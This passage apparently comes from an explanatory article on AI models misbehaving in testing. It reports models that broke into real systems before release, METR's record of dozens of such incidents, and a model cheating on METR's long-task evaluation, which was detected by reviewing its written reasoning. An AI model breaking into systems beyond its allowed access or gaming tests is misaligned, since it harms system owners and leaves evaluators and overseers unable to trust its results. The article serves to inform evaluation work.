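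Axios reports similar behaviour at Anthropic and Meta, which have both said their models broke into real systems during testing before release. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports don't show how often the behaviour occurs, since they include only cases that someone detected.

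Cheating also makes it hard to measure what models can do. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. The evaluators could calculate both figures only because they had a way to recognise cheating other than the score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one such check, an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. Like a report from another state, the reasoning provided evidence from outside the reward channel, but it is a safe source only if it reflects what the model actually did.
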